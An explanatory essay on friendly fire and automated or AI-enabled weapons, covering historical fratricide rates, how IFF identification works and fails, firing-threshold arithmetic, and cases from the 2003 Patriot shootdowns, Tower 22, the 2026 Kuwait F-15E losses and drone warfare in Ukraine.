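# Friendly fire and casualty risk from military AI that works badly alongside soldiers

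## Friendly fire, and how machines came to share the decision to shoot

Friendly fire is an attack on one's own or allied forces that was meant for the enemy, whether a person or a machine carried it out. Military reports also call it fratricide. It is an old problem. In November 1758, two British Army detachments, one led by George Washington, mistook each other for the French in fog and failing light, and the shooting killed between 13 and 40 men. The episode opens the historical chapter of *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on technology.

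Armed forces have automated parts of targeting and firing since the 1970s. Computers sort what a radar detects, recommend targets and, in some weapons, fire unless an operator stops them. More recent weapons, vehicles and decision aids are AI-enabled, meaning that software, usually trained by machine learning, does part of the perceiving, deciding or acting. Most of the documented deaths come from the older automated air defences, including the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003.

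### What counts

No single definition of friendly fire is generally accepted. The broadest covers anyone hurt by their own side's weapons, except by a weapon they were operating themselves. Under it, a faulty artillery shell that falls short and hits friendly troops is friendly fire, but one that bursts in the gun and kills its crew is an accident. In the early 1990s, the US Army's training command used a much narrower definition, which counted only deliberate fire at friends whom the shooter mistook for the enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment used a definition between these two, which excluded only purely mechanical failures. It found that excluding them changed the totals little, because equipment failure alone rarely causes these deaths.

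The boundary between friendly fire and mechanical failure is harder to draw with automated weapons. If a system classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile and fires, this counts as friendly fire, because the system worked as designed but acted on a wrong classification. A gun that goes off because a part has jammed is closer to the bursting shell.

Friendly fire does not include harm to civilians, such as the 1968 accident in which a faulty bomb rack on an American F-4 released napalm onto a church in Vietnam and killed 13 civilians. The wider term "unintended engagement" covers any use of force against soldiers, civilians or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

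On 6 December 2026 the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Anyone searching official records from before and after that date will need both terms.

### How often people do it without machines

Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 percent, and 72 of the 467 non-fatal casualties, or 15 percent. (One table in the Office of Technology Assessment study lists 146 deaths, which also gives 24 percent.) The figures shocked people because military writers had long put the share near 2 percent. Lieutenant Colonel Charles Shrader had studied 269 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, and in 1982 he put such losses at "something less than two percent" of battle casualties,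 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire*. But a collection of known incidents is a poor basis for a rate, because it leaves out cases that went unnoticed or unreported.

Doctors who examined the casualties found far more. James Hopkins recorded the cause of every wound in his battalion on New Georgia and in Burma during the Second World War, and interviewed men after each action. He attributed 16 percent of the deaths and 19 percent of the wounds to friendly fire. Those figures include weapons accidents; under the Army's narrower definition, they fall to 13 and 14 percent. A survey of 395 deaths on the Pacific island of Bougainville in 1944 attributed 16 percent to friendly fire. Autopsies on 99 of the dead there put the share at 30 percent, or 24 percent under the narrower definition. In Vietnam, an Army survey could not measure friendly fire directly, but four types of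 weapon that were almost certainly in American or allied hands caused 11 percent of the casualties.

These were small samples, several of them from close fighting in jungle, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought it was impossible to determine an accurate overall rate. Its suggestion that 15 to 20 percent "may be the norm" is a reasonable guess from limited data. The evidence against the 2 percent figure is much stronger, since the rate was well above that in every careful survey.

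Comparing wars is even harder, partly because friendly fire can be identified only if evidence of it survives. After a night battle off Guadalcanal, the crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* found 19 hits from shells loaded with green dye, the colour the American cruiser *San Francisco* used to mark its splashes. Without the dye, those hits would probably have been recorded as Japanese. In the 1991 Gulf War, only American tanks fired depleted uranium, which leaves a detectable trace on what it hits, so investigators could identify cases that would have been missed in earlier wars.

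The rate depends as much on the denominator. The enemy and other causes accounted for 113 of the American combat deaths in the Gulf. If that number had been ten times larger, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have made up 3 percent of the total. Some analysts instead compared them with the 20,000 or more Iraqis killed, which gives a rate far below 1 percent. A claim that an AI-enabled system causes less friendly fire than soldiers do needs to be checked in the same way, for whether it means less per death, per shot, or per hour of use.

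The typical mistake has changed too. CALL, the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, attributed almost three quarters of incidents in earlier twentieth-century wars to aircraft and artillery, whose crews often could not see whom they were hitting. In the Gulf War, an unusual number of incidents involved gunners firing directly at vehicles they could see but had misidentified. In *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (Garamone, 1999), Major Bill McKean, who ran a Pentagon identification programme, explained that the weapons could kill at a greater range than the crews could tell friend from foe.

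### From detection to firing

An attack begins when a person or machine detects an object, such as a blip on a radar or a warm patch in a thermal sight. The next step is to classify the object, often in several stages. The first may be to tell whether it is a rock or a vehicle, and the second whether a vehicle has wheels or tracks. If it is a tank, the remaining questions are who built it and, if it is foreign-made, whether it belongs to an ally or the enemy. The third step is to decide whether to attack. Even a certain identification does not settle this, because the target may be out of range or a nearer one may be more dangerous. Finally, the weapon has to hit the target. Modern weapons nearly always do, so most of the danger lies in the earlier steps.

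Combat identification is the process of deciding whether an object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The shooter draws on several kinds of information, including where friendly and enemy units are supposed to be and evidence about the particular object, such as its reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal. This signal is a coded radio question that friendly transponders answer. When the shooter is still in doubt, the rules of engagement determine what to do, for instance whether to treat an ambiguous aircraft as friendly until proven hostile or the reverse.

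In an Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, poor coordination accounted for 45 percent and target misidentification for 26 percent. Better identification could still prevent more than that 26 percent, because most friendly fire deaths follow a chain of errors, and correct information at any point in the chain can prevent them. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a computer simulation of land combat in which friendly fire disappeared when every unit had perfect knowledge of positions, and also when every unit had perfect identification instead.

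Machines can take over some or all of these steps. The table shows the usual division of work in an air defence system.

| | Detecting and classifying | Deciding to fire | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manual control** | Human, with the help of sensors | Human | No shot |
| **Semi-automatic mode** | Machine; the human adds outside information | Machine recommends, human must approve | No shot |
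| **Automatic mode** | Machine; the human checks if time allows | Machine, unless a human stops it | The system fires |
| **Full autonomy** | Machine | Machine | The system fires, and no human can intervene |

Engineers describe semi-automatic operation as having a human "in the loop" and automatic operation as having one "on the loop". The difference matters for friendly fire because a tired or confused operator in semi-automatic mode may let an enemy missile through, while the same operator in automatic mode may let the system kill a friendly pilot. In either mode, a Patriot operator who sees the mistake in time can still abort the interceptor in flight.

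Patriot also shows how soldiers came to share the decision to shoot with machines. Hawley (2017), who worked with the system for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist, writes in *Patriot Wars* that one of the contractor's engineers told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in the opening minutes of a nuclear war, and the computer did most of the work after a human gave the go-ahead. Patriot works much lower down, in airspace where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes of identity are far more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched to it in 1991 because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a human to take part in each step, although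 the system had not become any better at recognising friendly aircraft.

### Written rules and learned ones

Patriot's engagement logic followed rules that people wrote. In such a system, an engineer might specify that an object descending above a certain speed and at a certain angle counts as a ballistic missile. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In machine learning, developers instead collect many examples, such as labelled pictures of vehicles, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's output matches the labels. Such a model can often recognise a half-hidden tank that nobody could describe in rules, but nobody can read its criteria from those numbers. After a wrong shot, an investigator can trace which written rule applied and an engineer can rewrite it. With a learned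 model, they have to test many inputs to infer what went wrong, and retraining to fix one error may introduce another. Learned models can also fail when inputs in use differ from the training data, a problem called distribution shift, and they may give a wrong answer with high confidence. In many designs, a learned recogniser feeds its output into engagement rules that people wrote.

### How such a system can cost friendly lives

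The most direct way military AI can harm the soldiers it works alongside is by attacking them. An early case from the Gulf War involved HARM, a missile that homes in on radar signals. On 2 February 1991, an American aircraft fired one that failed to lock properly onto its intended target and hit a US Army radar instead, wounding two soldiers. A human had decided to fire, but the missile's own seeker then locked onto the wrong target.

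A system can also fail to protect the people who rely on it. Identification rules strict enough to prevent every mistaken shot would let more enemies through, and beyond some point the extra losses to enemy fire would outnumber the friendly lives saved. After a US Navy jet was lost in 1991, critics alleged that overly strict rules had earlier prevented an attack on the Iraqi fighter that shot it down. The Defense Department was uncertain but thought a ground-launched missile was more likely to have hit the jet. Deaths caused by overly strict rules are hard to count because records will usually list only enemy fire as the cause.

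A machine can injure soldiers without making a targeting mistake. An uncrewed vehicle can run a soldier over, and a powered turret can swing too far. In Vietnam, the rod that kept a helicopter's door gun from pointing too far forward broke. The gunner, following a target, shot into his own cockpit and wounded the pilot. On an automated gun, software may enforce the equivalent limit.

Soldiers may instead stop using the system and lose whatever help it gave. The Army's lessons-learned centre listed "hesitation to use supporting combat systems" among the effects of friendly fire, along with lost initiative and lost confidence in leaders. If the system was dangerous, avoiding it may save lives. If it was mostly sound, the troops go without its protection, and the resulting deaths again look like ordinary enemy action.

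### Moving, heterogeneous, hostile

Performance on a test range is a weak guide to performance in battle, because a battlefield is moving, varied and hostile. These three problems are old, and the Office of Technology Assessment gives a wartime example of each.

In 1939 German troops in Poland marked their lines with coloured panels for their own pilots. This worked until the Polish front broke and the army began to advance quickly. One panzer division then reported "constant" attacks by German aircraft. The lines had moved, and the pilots had been relying on them to identify friendly troops rather than on recognising German tanks.

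Many kinds of units, often from several countries, operate together in battle. In August 1944, American troops in France burned yellow smoke to show that they were friendly. The Royal Air Force was using yellow smoke to mark its targets, so its aircraft bombed the troops more as they burned more smoke.

Enemies also cause confusion deliberately. In January 1945, German tank crews held their fire until an American barrage began, so that the Americans would think their own shells were falling short and call off the barrage, which they did. A recognition model faces the same conditions, with changing surroundings, allied equipment that may be missing from its training data, and an enemy trying to deceive it.

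### Kuwait, March 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about seven in the morning local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The cause was under investigation.

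Some commentators took "air defences" to mean missile launchers on the ground. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported on 5 March that "the general consensus" pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot, and on that basis warned about leaving lethal decisions to machines. It mentioned a competing account but gave it less weight.

The competing account was that a pilot had shot down the jets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and said that ground-launched missiles were no longer the leading theory. According to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down...* (2026), three unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that a single jet had fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft. The physical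 evidence also tends to support this account. Video showed one F-15E falling with its tail fins gone, and every crew member survived, which suggests small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. But TWZ could not confirm the Journal's report and did not rule out a ground-based weapon.

Neither government appears to have published a finding since. In June three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their low-level raid had caused the confusion. Binnie (2026) reported the claim in *Iran conflict 2026* and described the single-fighter account as still uncorroborated. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, cited only CENTCOM's statement from March. In December Toropin still attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences.

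An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. The next day, Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, cited unnamed people who blamed another American fighter. CENTCOM confirmed on 6 December that a US aircraft had targeted it. The early anonymous sources were right in this case, which is perhaps a small reason to take the Kuwaiti F/A-18 account seriously.

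If that account is correct, someone in a cockpit decided to fire, and the incident is not evidence about automated launchers. If a Patriot battery did fire, blaming the machine would still require knowing whether the battery was in semi-automatic or automatic mode, and no public account gives the mode.

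## How a weapon tells friend from foe

Whoever fired on three American F-15Es over Kuwait mistook them for enemies, although F-15Es carry a radio transponder meant to prevent that mistake. The transponder is one half of an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, and it replies to a coded signal from the other half, the interrogator. European Security & Defence (2022) lists fighters, surface-to-air missile batteries, radars, early-warning aircraft and air-defence ships among the users of interrogators. Military aircraft and warships carry transponders. Most infantry and small drones have neither device, so their own side has to recognise them by weaker evidence.

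### Question, reply, display

The exchange starts once a radar has detected an object and its computer has opened a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and identity. The interrogator beams a query at the object, commonly on 1,030 megahertz, and a friendly transponder replies on a different frequency, commonly 1,090 megahertz. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the query and reply take 400 microseconds to go there and back, the transponder is about 60 kilometres away, ignoring its own short delay. The computer uses that distance and the beam's direction to match the reply to a radar track, then shows the operator a friendly symbol.

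Air traffic controllers use the same kind of exchange to learn an airliner's identity and altitude. These civil replies don't prove allegiance, because anyone with a transponder can send them. RF Cafe, a reference site for radio engineers, describes several military modes that are just as open, with codes the pilot sets by hand. Mode 4 was the only encrypted military mode for decades.

A Mode 4 question consists of four synchronising pulses and up to 32 more that carry a coded message. The interrogator and the transponder hold the same secret key, which the force changes regularly. The transponder checks the message against the key and does not reply if it is invalid, so an enemy cannot make friendly aircraft reveal themselves by sending false questions. If the message is valid, the transponder sends three pulses after a coded delay, and the interrogator accepts the reply only if the delay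 is right.

This can break down at any step. A crew may load the wrong key, or a banking aircraft's wing may block its antenna from the interrogator. Two aircraft flying close together may reply at the same moment, and their overlapping pulses make both replies unreadable. In a briefing on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army said that so many interrogators had queried the aircraft in earlier exercises that their transponders jammed (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*). The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq. Its members had expected this from training exercises and were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

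Because of these faults, a force has to treat silence as "unknown". An enemy can hardly produce a correct reply without the key, so a reply is strong evidence of a friend, though not quite proof, since the computer can attach it to the wrong one of two neighbouring tracks. Silence may come from an enemy, but also from an airliner, an ally with incompatible equipment, a friend with a blown fuse, or a pilot who has put the transponder on standby to avoid revealing the aircraft's position. A force that treated silence as hostile would have a reason to fire on any of them.

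Mode 5, NATO's mandatory replacement for Mode 4, uses a modern digital signal and new encryption. According to FlightGlobal, the reasons for replacing Mode 4 include short range, garbled replies and doubts about the security of its code. Army Recognition, in a report on a manufacturer's new transponders, adds that Mode 5 has a longer range. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a review by the Pentagon's operational test office for the 2014 fiscal year, describes how Mode 5 reduces the risk of friendly fire. Each transponder waits a random interval before replying, which keeps the replies of neighbouring aircraft from overlapping. A shooter can also send a "lethal interrogation" just before firing, which a Mode 5 transponder answers even on standby.

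In June 2013 American and allied crews flew 272 sorties off the US East Coast to test whether equipment from different makers worked together. The equipment worked on twelve kinds of aircraft and ground system, but the testers found deficiencies in Patriot and in Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air defence system. Neither could make full use of the lethal interrogation. Aegis also missed the start of its part in the exercise because the published procedure for switching on its Mode 5 interrogator was wrong. The armed services planned fixes and aimed to have Mode 5 in full operation by the 2020 fiscal year. Newer equipment can still fail. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had faults in its identification friend or foe (IFF) system when it shot down an American fighter in December 2024.

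### Evidence when no reply comes

Flight path and speed are the easiest evidence to get, since every radar track includes them. An aircraft that flies at a steady height along a published air route is probably an airliner, while something that falls steeply at several times the speed of sound is probably a ballistic missile. But the categories overlap. A fighter that descends quickly towards a missile battery on its way home can look like a missile homing in on the battery's radar for some seconds. In 2003, Patriot's software twice classified friendly aircraft as missiles.

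A radar echo can help identify an aircraft's type. The spinning blades in a jet engine add a characteristic flicker to the echo, and a high-resolution radar can measure the aircraft's length. Software compares these features with a library of known aircraft. This works only from some angles, because the airframe often hides the blades, and it fails for types missing from the library. Receivers can also recognise an aircraft by the signals of its own radar, as long as the pilot leaves the radar on. Both methods identify the type of aircraft but not its owner, which is a problem when opposing sides have bought the same type, as France and Iraq had with the Mirage F1 in the 1991 Gulf War.

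Forces can also agree in advance where friends will be. The Army's 2003 briefing distinguished "positive" identification, which is electronic, from "procedural" identification, which relies on rules such as safe areas for friendly aircraft. It recommended more use of procedural identification because the electronic kind had shown "low reliability", and the Defense Science Board also called for safe return corridors. But a pilot with a damaged aircraft or little fuel may take the shortest way home, news of a changed corridor may not reach every battery, and an enemy who works out where the corridor is can fly along it. The British Tornado that a Patriot destroyed in March 2003 had reportedly returned outside the zone cleared for friendly aircraft.

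Position reports fill some of the gaps. A unit with a satellite-navigation receiver sends its location over a data network, and others see it on a map. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) describes software that monitored hundreds of soldiers, vehicles and robots in this way. Friendly positions were precise and trustworthy, but the system inferred enemy positions from sensors, and these were highly uncertain. When reports failed to arrive, the human in charge had to allow for the gap. Like IFF, a map of friendly units is therefore good evidence that the units it shows are friendly, but poor evidence that anyone missing from it is an enemy.

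The remaining method is to look at the target with an optical sight, a thermal camera or, increasingly, image-recognition software. The range at which gunners can recognise a target was already too short in the Gulf War, and it is even shorter in darkness or dust, or when a ridge partly hides the target.

Shooters combine these sources hoping to catch an error in one by checking it against the others, which works only if the sources fail for different reasons. An aircraft with an electrical fault may lose its transponder, voice radio and navigation together. An air defense crew then sees an aircraft that sends no IFF reply, doesn't answer radio calls and flies outside the corridor. This single fault can look like three separate signs of an enemy.

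### The threshold

Suppose a weapon's software scores each tracked object from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles an enemy, and recommends firing at anything above a threshold. If the threshold is 90, a cruise missile that scores 85 gets through. If it is lowered to 60, the software recommends firing at that missile, but also at a friendly jet that scores 70. As long as some friends score higher than some enemies, no threshold avoids both errors. Better sensors can reduce this overlap in scores.

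The right setting depends on what each error costs. Call the loss from shooting a friend F, the loss from letting an enemy through E, and the probability that the object is an enemy p. Firing then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and holding fire has an expected loss of p × E. Firing is the better choice when

p > F / (F + E)

If shooting down a friendly aircraft would be as bad as letting a missile through, the shooter should fire whenever the track is more likely than not to be an enemy. If the missile would kill ten times as many people as the aircraft carries, the threshold drops to 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Among tracks that only just meet that threshold, a battery following this rule would shoot down ten friendly aircraft for every missile. That might be defensible for a crowded barracks under attack, but hardly for an empty runway, so a single fixed threshold will be wrong for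 one of them.

The formula leaves out a third option, waiting to gather more evidence. Waiting adds almost no risk when a slow aircraft is 80 kilometres away, but when a missile is seconds from impact, waiting amounts to holding fire.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The probability p depends heavily on how many friends and enemies are in the air. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30-day campaign in 2003. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each of these missiles.

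Bayes' rule shows how to combine these numbers with a system's error rates. If an "alarm" means that the system has classified an object as a missile, the probability that the object really is one is

P(missile | alarm) = P(alarm | missile) × P(missile) / [P(alarm | missile) × P(missile) + P(alarm | friend) × P(friend)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(alarm | friend) is the chance that a friendly aircraft triggers an alarm. The top line counts the correct alarms and the bottom line counts all alarms.

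As an illustration, suppose that the system recognises every real missile and misreads one friendly sortie in 20,000. The nine missiles then produce nine correct alarms. The 41,000 sorties produce 41,000 / 20,000, or 2.05, false ones. The probability that an alarm is real is 9 / 11.05, or 81 percent. About two of every eleven "missiles" are friendly aircraft, even though the system handles 99.995 percent of friendly sorties correctly. The result changes quickly with the error rate:

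| Friendly sorties misread as missiles | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Share of all alarms that are friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 205 | 96% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 20.5 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2.05 | 19% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.2 | 2% |

None of these rates was measured on Patriot. The figure of 1 in 20,000 was chosen to yield about two errors, because Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft in the war. Many sorties also never came near a battery, while others passed several, each of which had repeated chances to make a mistake. The Defense Science Board thought that the roughly 60 batteries might have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If they made two million, two fatal misreadings would mean one error per million observations, which is too rare for any realistic test programme to reveal.

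The 81 percent figure is also an average over 30 days, and the chance that an alarm is real changes from hour to hour. Missiles tend to arrive in salvos, and satellites can often detect the launch. Shortly after a satellite warning, an alarm is more than 81 percent likely to be real. A lone alarm on a quiet night, while bombers are flying home, is much less likely to be real.

By the same arithmetic, a missing IFF reply is weak evidence that an object is a missile. If one friendly aircraft in ten fails to reply and no missile ever replies, silence is ten times as likely from a missile as from a friend. But friends outnumbered missiles by about 4,600 to 1 at the start, so a silent object is still about 460 times as likely to be a friend as a missile. If half of all friendly replies fail, silence only doubles the odds of a missile. Reliable transponders across the fleet therefore protect even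 the aircraft whose own transponder is working, because a missing reply becomes stronger evidence of a missile and crews can hesitate less over real attackers.

### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan near the borders of Syria and Iraq. It killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 people. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited two unnamed officials who said that an American drone had been returning to the base at the same time and that the defenders might have confused the two. If so, they let an enemy drone through because they took it for a friendly one, the opposite of the mistake in the Patriot shootdowns.

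In February, a Washington Post report carried by The Spokesman-Review quoted officials who now believed instead that the drone had flown too low for the base to detect. The Army's full investigation, which the Post later obtained and Stars and Stripes (2025) described, contradicts this explanation and only partly supports the earlier one. At 5:30 in the morning, the operations centre crew watched an American drone finish its flight. A minute later, the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew kept their attention and their surveillance camera on the friendly drone as it landed. Nobody assessed the unknown object or ordered people to take cover, and about four minutes later it exploded.

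So the radar did detect something, and nobody seems to have positively identified it as friendly. Some doubt remains, because crew members told investigators they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought too distant to matter, and because the Army withheld more than half of the report's 4,500 pages. Still, the published findings indicate a failure of attention. IFF could have confirmed that the landing drone was American, but someone still had to look at the other track.

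The base's radars could not classify an object as a drone. Army Central, the command responsible for the region, had turned down requests for a better radar and for a system that could shoot drones down, so the base had to rely on electronic jamming. Investigators also listed exhaustion on 12-hour night shifts, poor training and confusion over who could give orders. They thought the attackers might have timed the strike to coincide with the landing.

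Ordering people to take cover requires much weaker evidence than firing does, because the order endangers no friendly pilot. Frequent false alarms are still harmful, since tired people stop running to the bunkers. But the crew had received a warning of a possible drone attack about 90 minutes earlier, and an unknown object was heading for the base. Any sensible weighing of the losses would have justified an alarm.

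### Infantry and small drones

A fighter jet has room for a transponder and usually an unobstructed line of sight to the radar. Transponders are less practical for soldiers on foot because they add weight and need batteries, walls and hills block their signals, and an enemy might locate the source of any reply. Ground forces therefore rely mostly on position reports, recognition marks and knowledge of the plan.

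Position reports go out of date quickly. A vehicle moving at 36 kilometres an hour covers 600 metres in a minute, so a report one minute old may show it behind a hill it has already crossed. If jamming cuts the network, the vehicle's symbol may stay on the map at its last known position and make the ground ahead look clear of friendly forces. Sending reports more often reduces the lag but uses more radio capacity and gives the enemy more transmissions to detect.

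Small drones are hard to identify for other reasons. They have small radar signatures, fly low and can pass between buildings and under trees, according to a document on remote identification from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. People can hear them at short range, but by early 2021 the fastest consumer models could cover 500 metres in under 13 seconds, which leaves a soldier who hears one little time to decide whose it is.

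A drone's make is also a poor guide to which side it belongs to, because both armies in Ukraine have used the same commercial models and their purpose-built ones often look alike. Radio signals have become less helpful too. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that in 2023 small attack drones mostly used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from 300 or 400 up to 1,200 megahertz. Some Russian drones carried Ukrainian SIM cards and communicated over Ukraine's mobile networks. Others trail an optical fibre instead of using a radio link, which protects them from jamming but removes the control signal that a listener might have recognised.

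### Ukraine's losses to its own side

Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, by Molloy's figures. Dimko Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the journalist Sinéad Baker that more than 60 might be in the air over a single mile of front. Many Ukrainian drones use the same frequencies as the Russian drones that Ukrainian forces are trying to jam. Zhluktenko said that jamming Russia's Zala reconnaissance drone also jams Ukraine's Shark. Frightened infantrymen sometimes jam every frequency they can, and another operator told Baker that some soldiers try to shoot down every drone they see.

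One remedy, described in *Ukraine War Tactics In 2024* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025) from interviews with Ukrainian brigades at the front, is to plan pauses in friendly jamming so that strike drones can get airborne. These pauses raise another form of the threshold problem, since an enemy drone may get through at the same time. The paper also reports that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets. That figure covers every cause, including enemy jamming and the operator's skill, so it does not measure losses to friendly jamming alone.

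The available figures for losses to a side's own fire all come from interested parties. Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian military technology group, and the cryptography company Cossack Labs developed an identification system called UA DroneID. Odessa Journal's *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe* reported in 2025 that Ukraine's own jammers, air defences and interceptors accounted for up to half of all downed Ukrainian drones before the system was introduced, when units often coordinated flights in chat groups. Aerorozvidka says such cases have since fallen by about 90 percent.

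The figure of "up to" half may come from the worst sector or month, and the report does not explain how anyone counted. It is often unclear whose jamming brought down a drone. The 90 percent figure could also partly reflect better coordination between units, which the developers introduced along with the equipment. A large improvement is plausible because the earlier arrangements were crude, but there is little reason to trust its exact size.

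Russian troops shoot down one in six of their own drones, according to Vladyslav Voloshyn, a Ukrainian military spokesman who cited intercepted communications and is quoted in Censor.NET's *Fiber-optic cable breaks, manufacturing defects, and "friendly fire"*. He said they lose nearly one in four to technical faults and one in five to broken fibres or flat batteries. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* reported in April 2026 that Russian fire groups often did not know the flight paths of friendly drones, and that soldiers who shot one down passed off the wreckage as Ukrainian to collect a reward. If that is common, Russia's own records will understate the problem. Both reports rest on Ukrainian claims about Russian forces, so the one-in-six figure is a rough indication at best.

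UA DroneID works much like traditional IFF. In a diagram by Cossack Labs, an interrogator sends the message "Introduce yourself" and a module on the drone returns its identity tag. The drone's ground station also sends its position to the military's digital map, so a unit can check a sighting against known friendly flights. The developers keep the requirements for manufacturers low because drone models change quickly. More than 15 manufacturers had adopted the system by the time of the 2025 report. Drones without it don't reply, and while such drones are common, a unit that gets no reply can't easily tell whether the drone is friendly or hostile.

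A Russian state-owned company announced tests of a similar drone transponder in April 2025, according to UNITED24 Media. It weighs less than 90 grams and has a stated range of 100 kilometres. Even a light transponder adds cost to a drone that may fly only once, and that flight often ends on the enemy's side of the line. UA DroneID's developers plan better physical protection for captured modules, since an enemy who extracted a working key might be able to impersonate a friend.

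In a coalition, weapons would have to recognize friends from several armies. Lassfolk and Kari (2025), in *Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms*, expect swarms that combine drones of different origins, abilities and levels of trust, with humans setting objectives and supervising. Giving every ally's drone the same key would simplify identification, but the loss of one drone could then compromise all of them.

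The people and machines that hunt drones already make both kinds of error, hitting friendly aircraft and sparing enemy ones. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, says in 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs* that crews flying interceptor drones sometimes destroy Ukrainian aircraft. They also hesitate to attack drones with unfamiliar shapes, which might belong to an intelligence service and be worth as much as $300,000. Some of the drones they spare may be Russian ones on their way home. Telling crews to be more careful would protect more Ukrainian drones but let more Russian ones escape. Telling them which secret flights to expect could reduce both errors, although the intelligence services might object.

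Soldiers have less and less time for such checks. Ukraine's mobile fire groups, which hunt drones from the ground, used to have about a minute to react, but may have only six seconds against the newer, faster Russian drones, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). That is too short to call a neighbouring unit and wait for an answer. An automatic query to a transponder or a shared map is still fast enough, if the friendly drone has the equipment and the network works.

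Automation is also taking over the last part of the interception. In June 2026, *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, described a system that automates 95 percent of the process and had already been tested in combat near Kharkiv. An operator selects a target and orders the attack, and the interceptor then flies to the enemy drone, identifies it and engages it on its own. The onboard identification could catch an operator's mistake by rejecting a friendly aircraft, but it could also lock onto a friendly aircraft flying near the target. Much depends on whether the software can tell a Russian drone from other objects in the sky or can only detect that something is there.

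Most of these errors destroy equipment and harm soldiers indirectly, when they lose a drone that was watching over them, but some kill aircrews. In October 2025, a Russian fighter reportedly shot down a Russian Ka-52 attack helicopter during a Ukrainian drone raid, killing its crew. NV's *Russian Ka-52 shot down by its own forces, crew killed* (2025) cites one Russian pro-war channel's claim that the fighter pilot mistook the helicopter for a drone. The independent outlet The Insider counted it as at least the 17th of its own aircraft that Russia had destroyed since the full-scale invasion began.

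## Automatic engagement and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing the three airmen aboard. The Patriot crews saw each aircraft only as a symbol on a screen, and the symbol indicated an incoming missile. Both losses are well documented for friendly fire incidents, but much of the American evidence is classified, and the published accounts disagree about how the launches happened.

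### From radar return to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in a van, where two soldiers run the engagement. As the radar follows an object, the computer calculates its height, speed and trajectory. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that the computer uses these to separate aircraft from missiles, tell types of missile apart and predict where a missile will land. It also considers any IFF reply, then displays its conclusion as an icon. Operators can query the system to check a classification. Hawley says the Army's changes to its training after 2003 included instruction in how to do this.

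Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the 2003 war, according to the Defense Science Board. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. A friendly jet was therefore outside Patriot's mission unless its icon wrongly marked it as a missile, in which case it became a target that the crew might have a minute or less to deal with.

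The crew can step in at several points. Before a launch, they can compare the track with outside information, for instance by asking battalion headquarters whether friendly aircraft are due. They then approve or stop the shot, depending on the mode, and can still abort the interceptor in flight. The launchers also have their own setting, "ready" or "standby", and cannot fire on standby whatever mode the battery is in.

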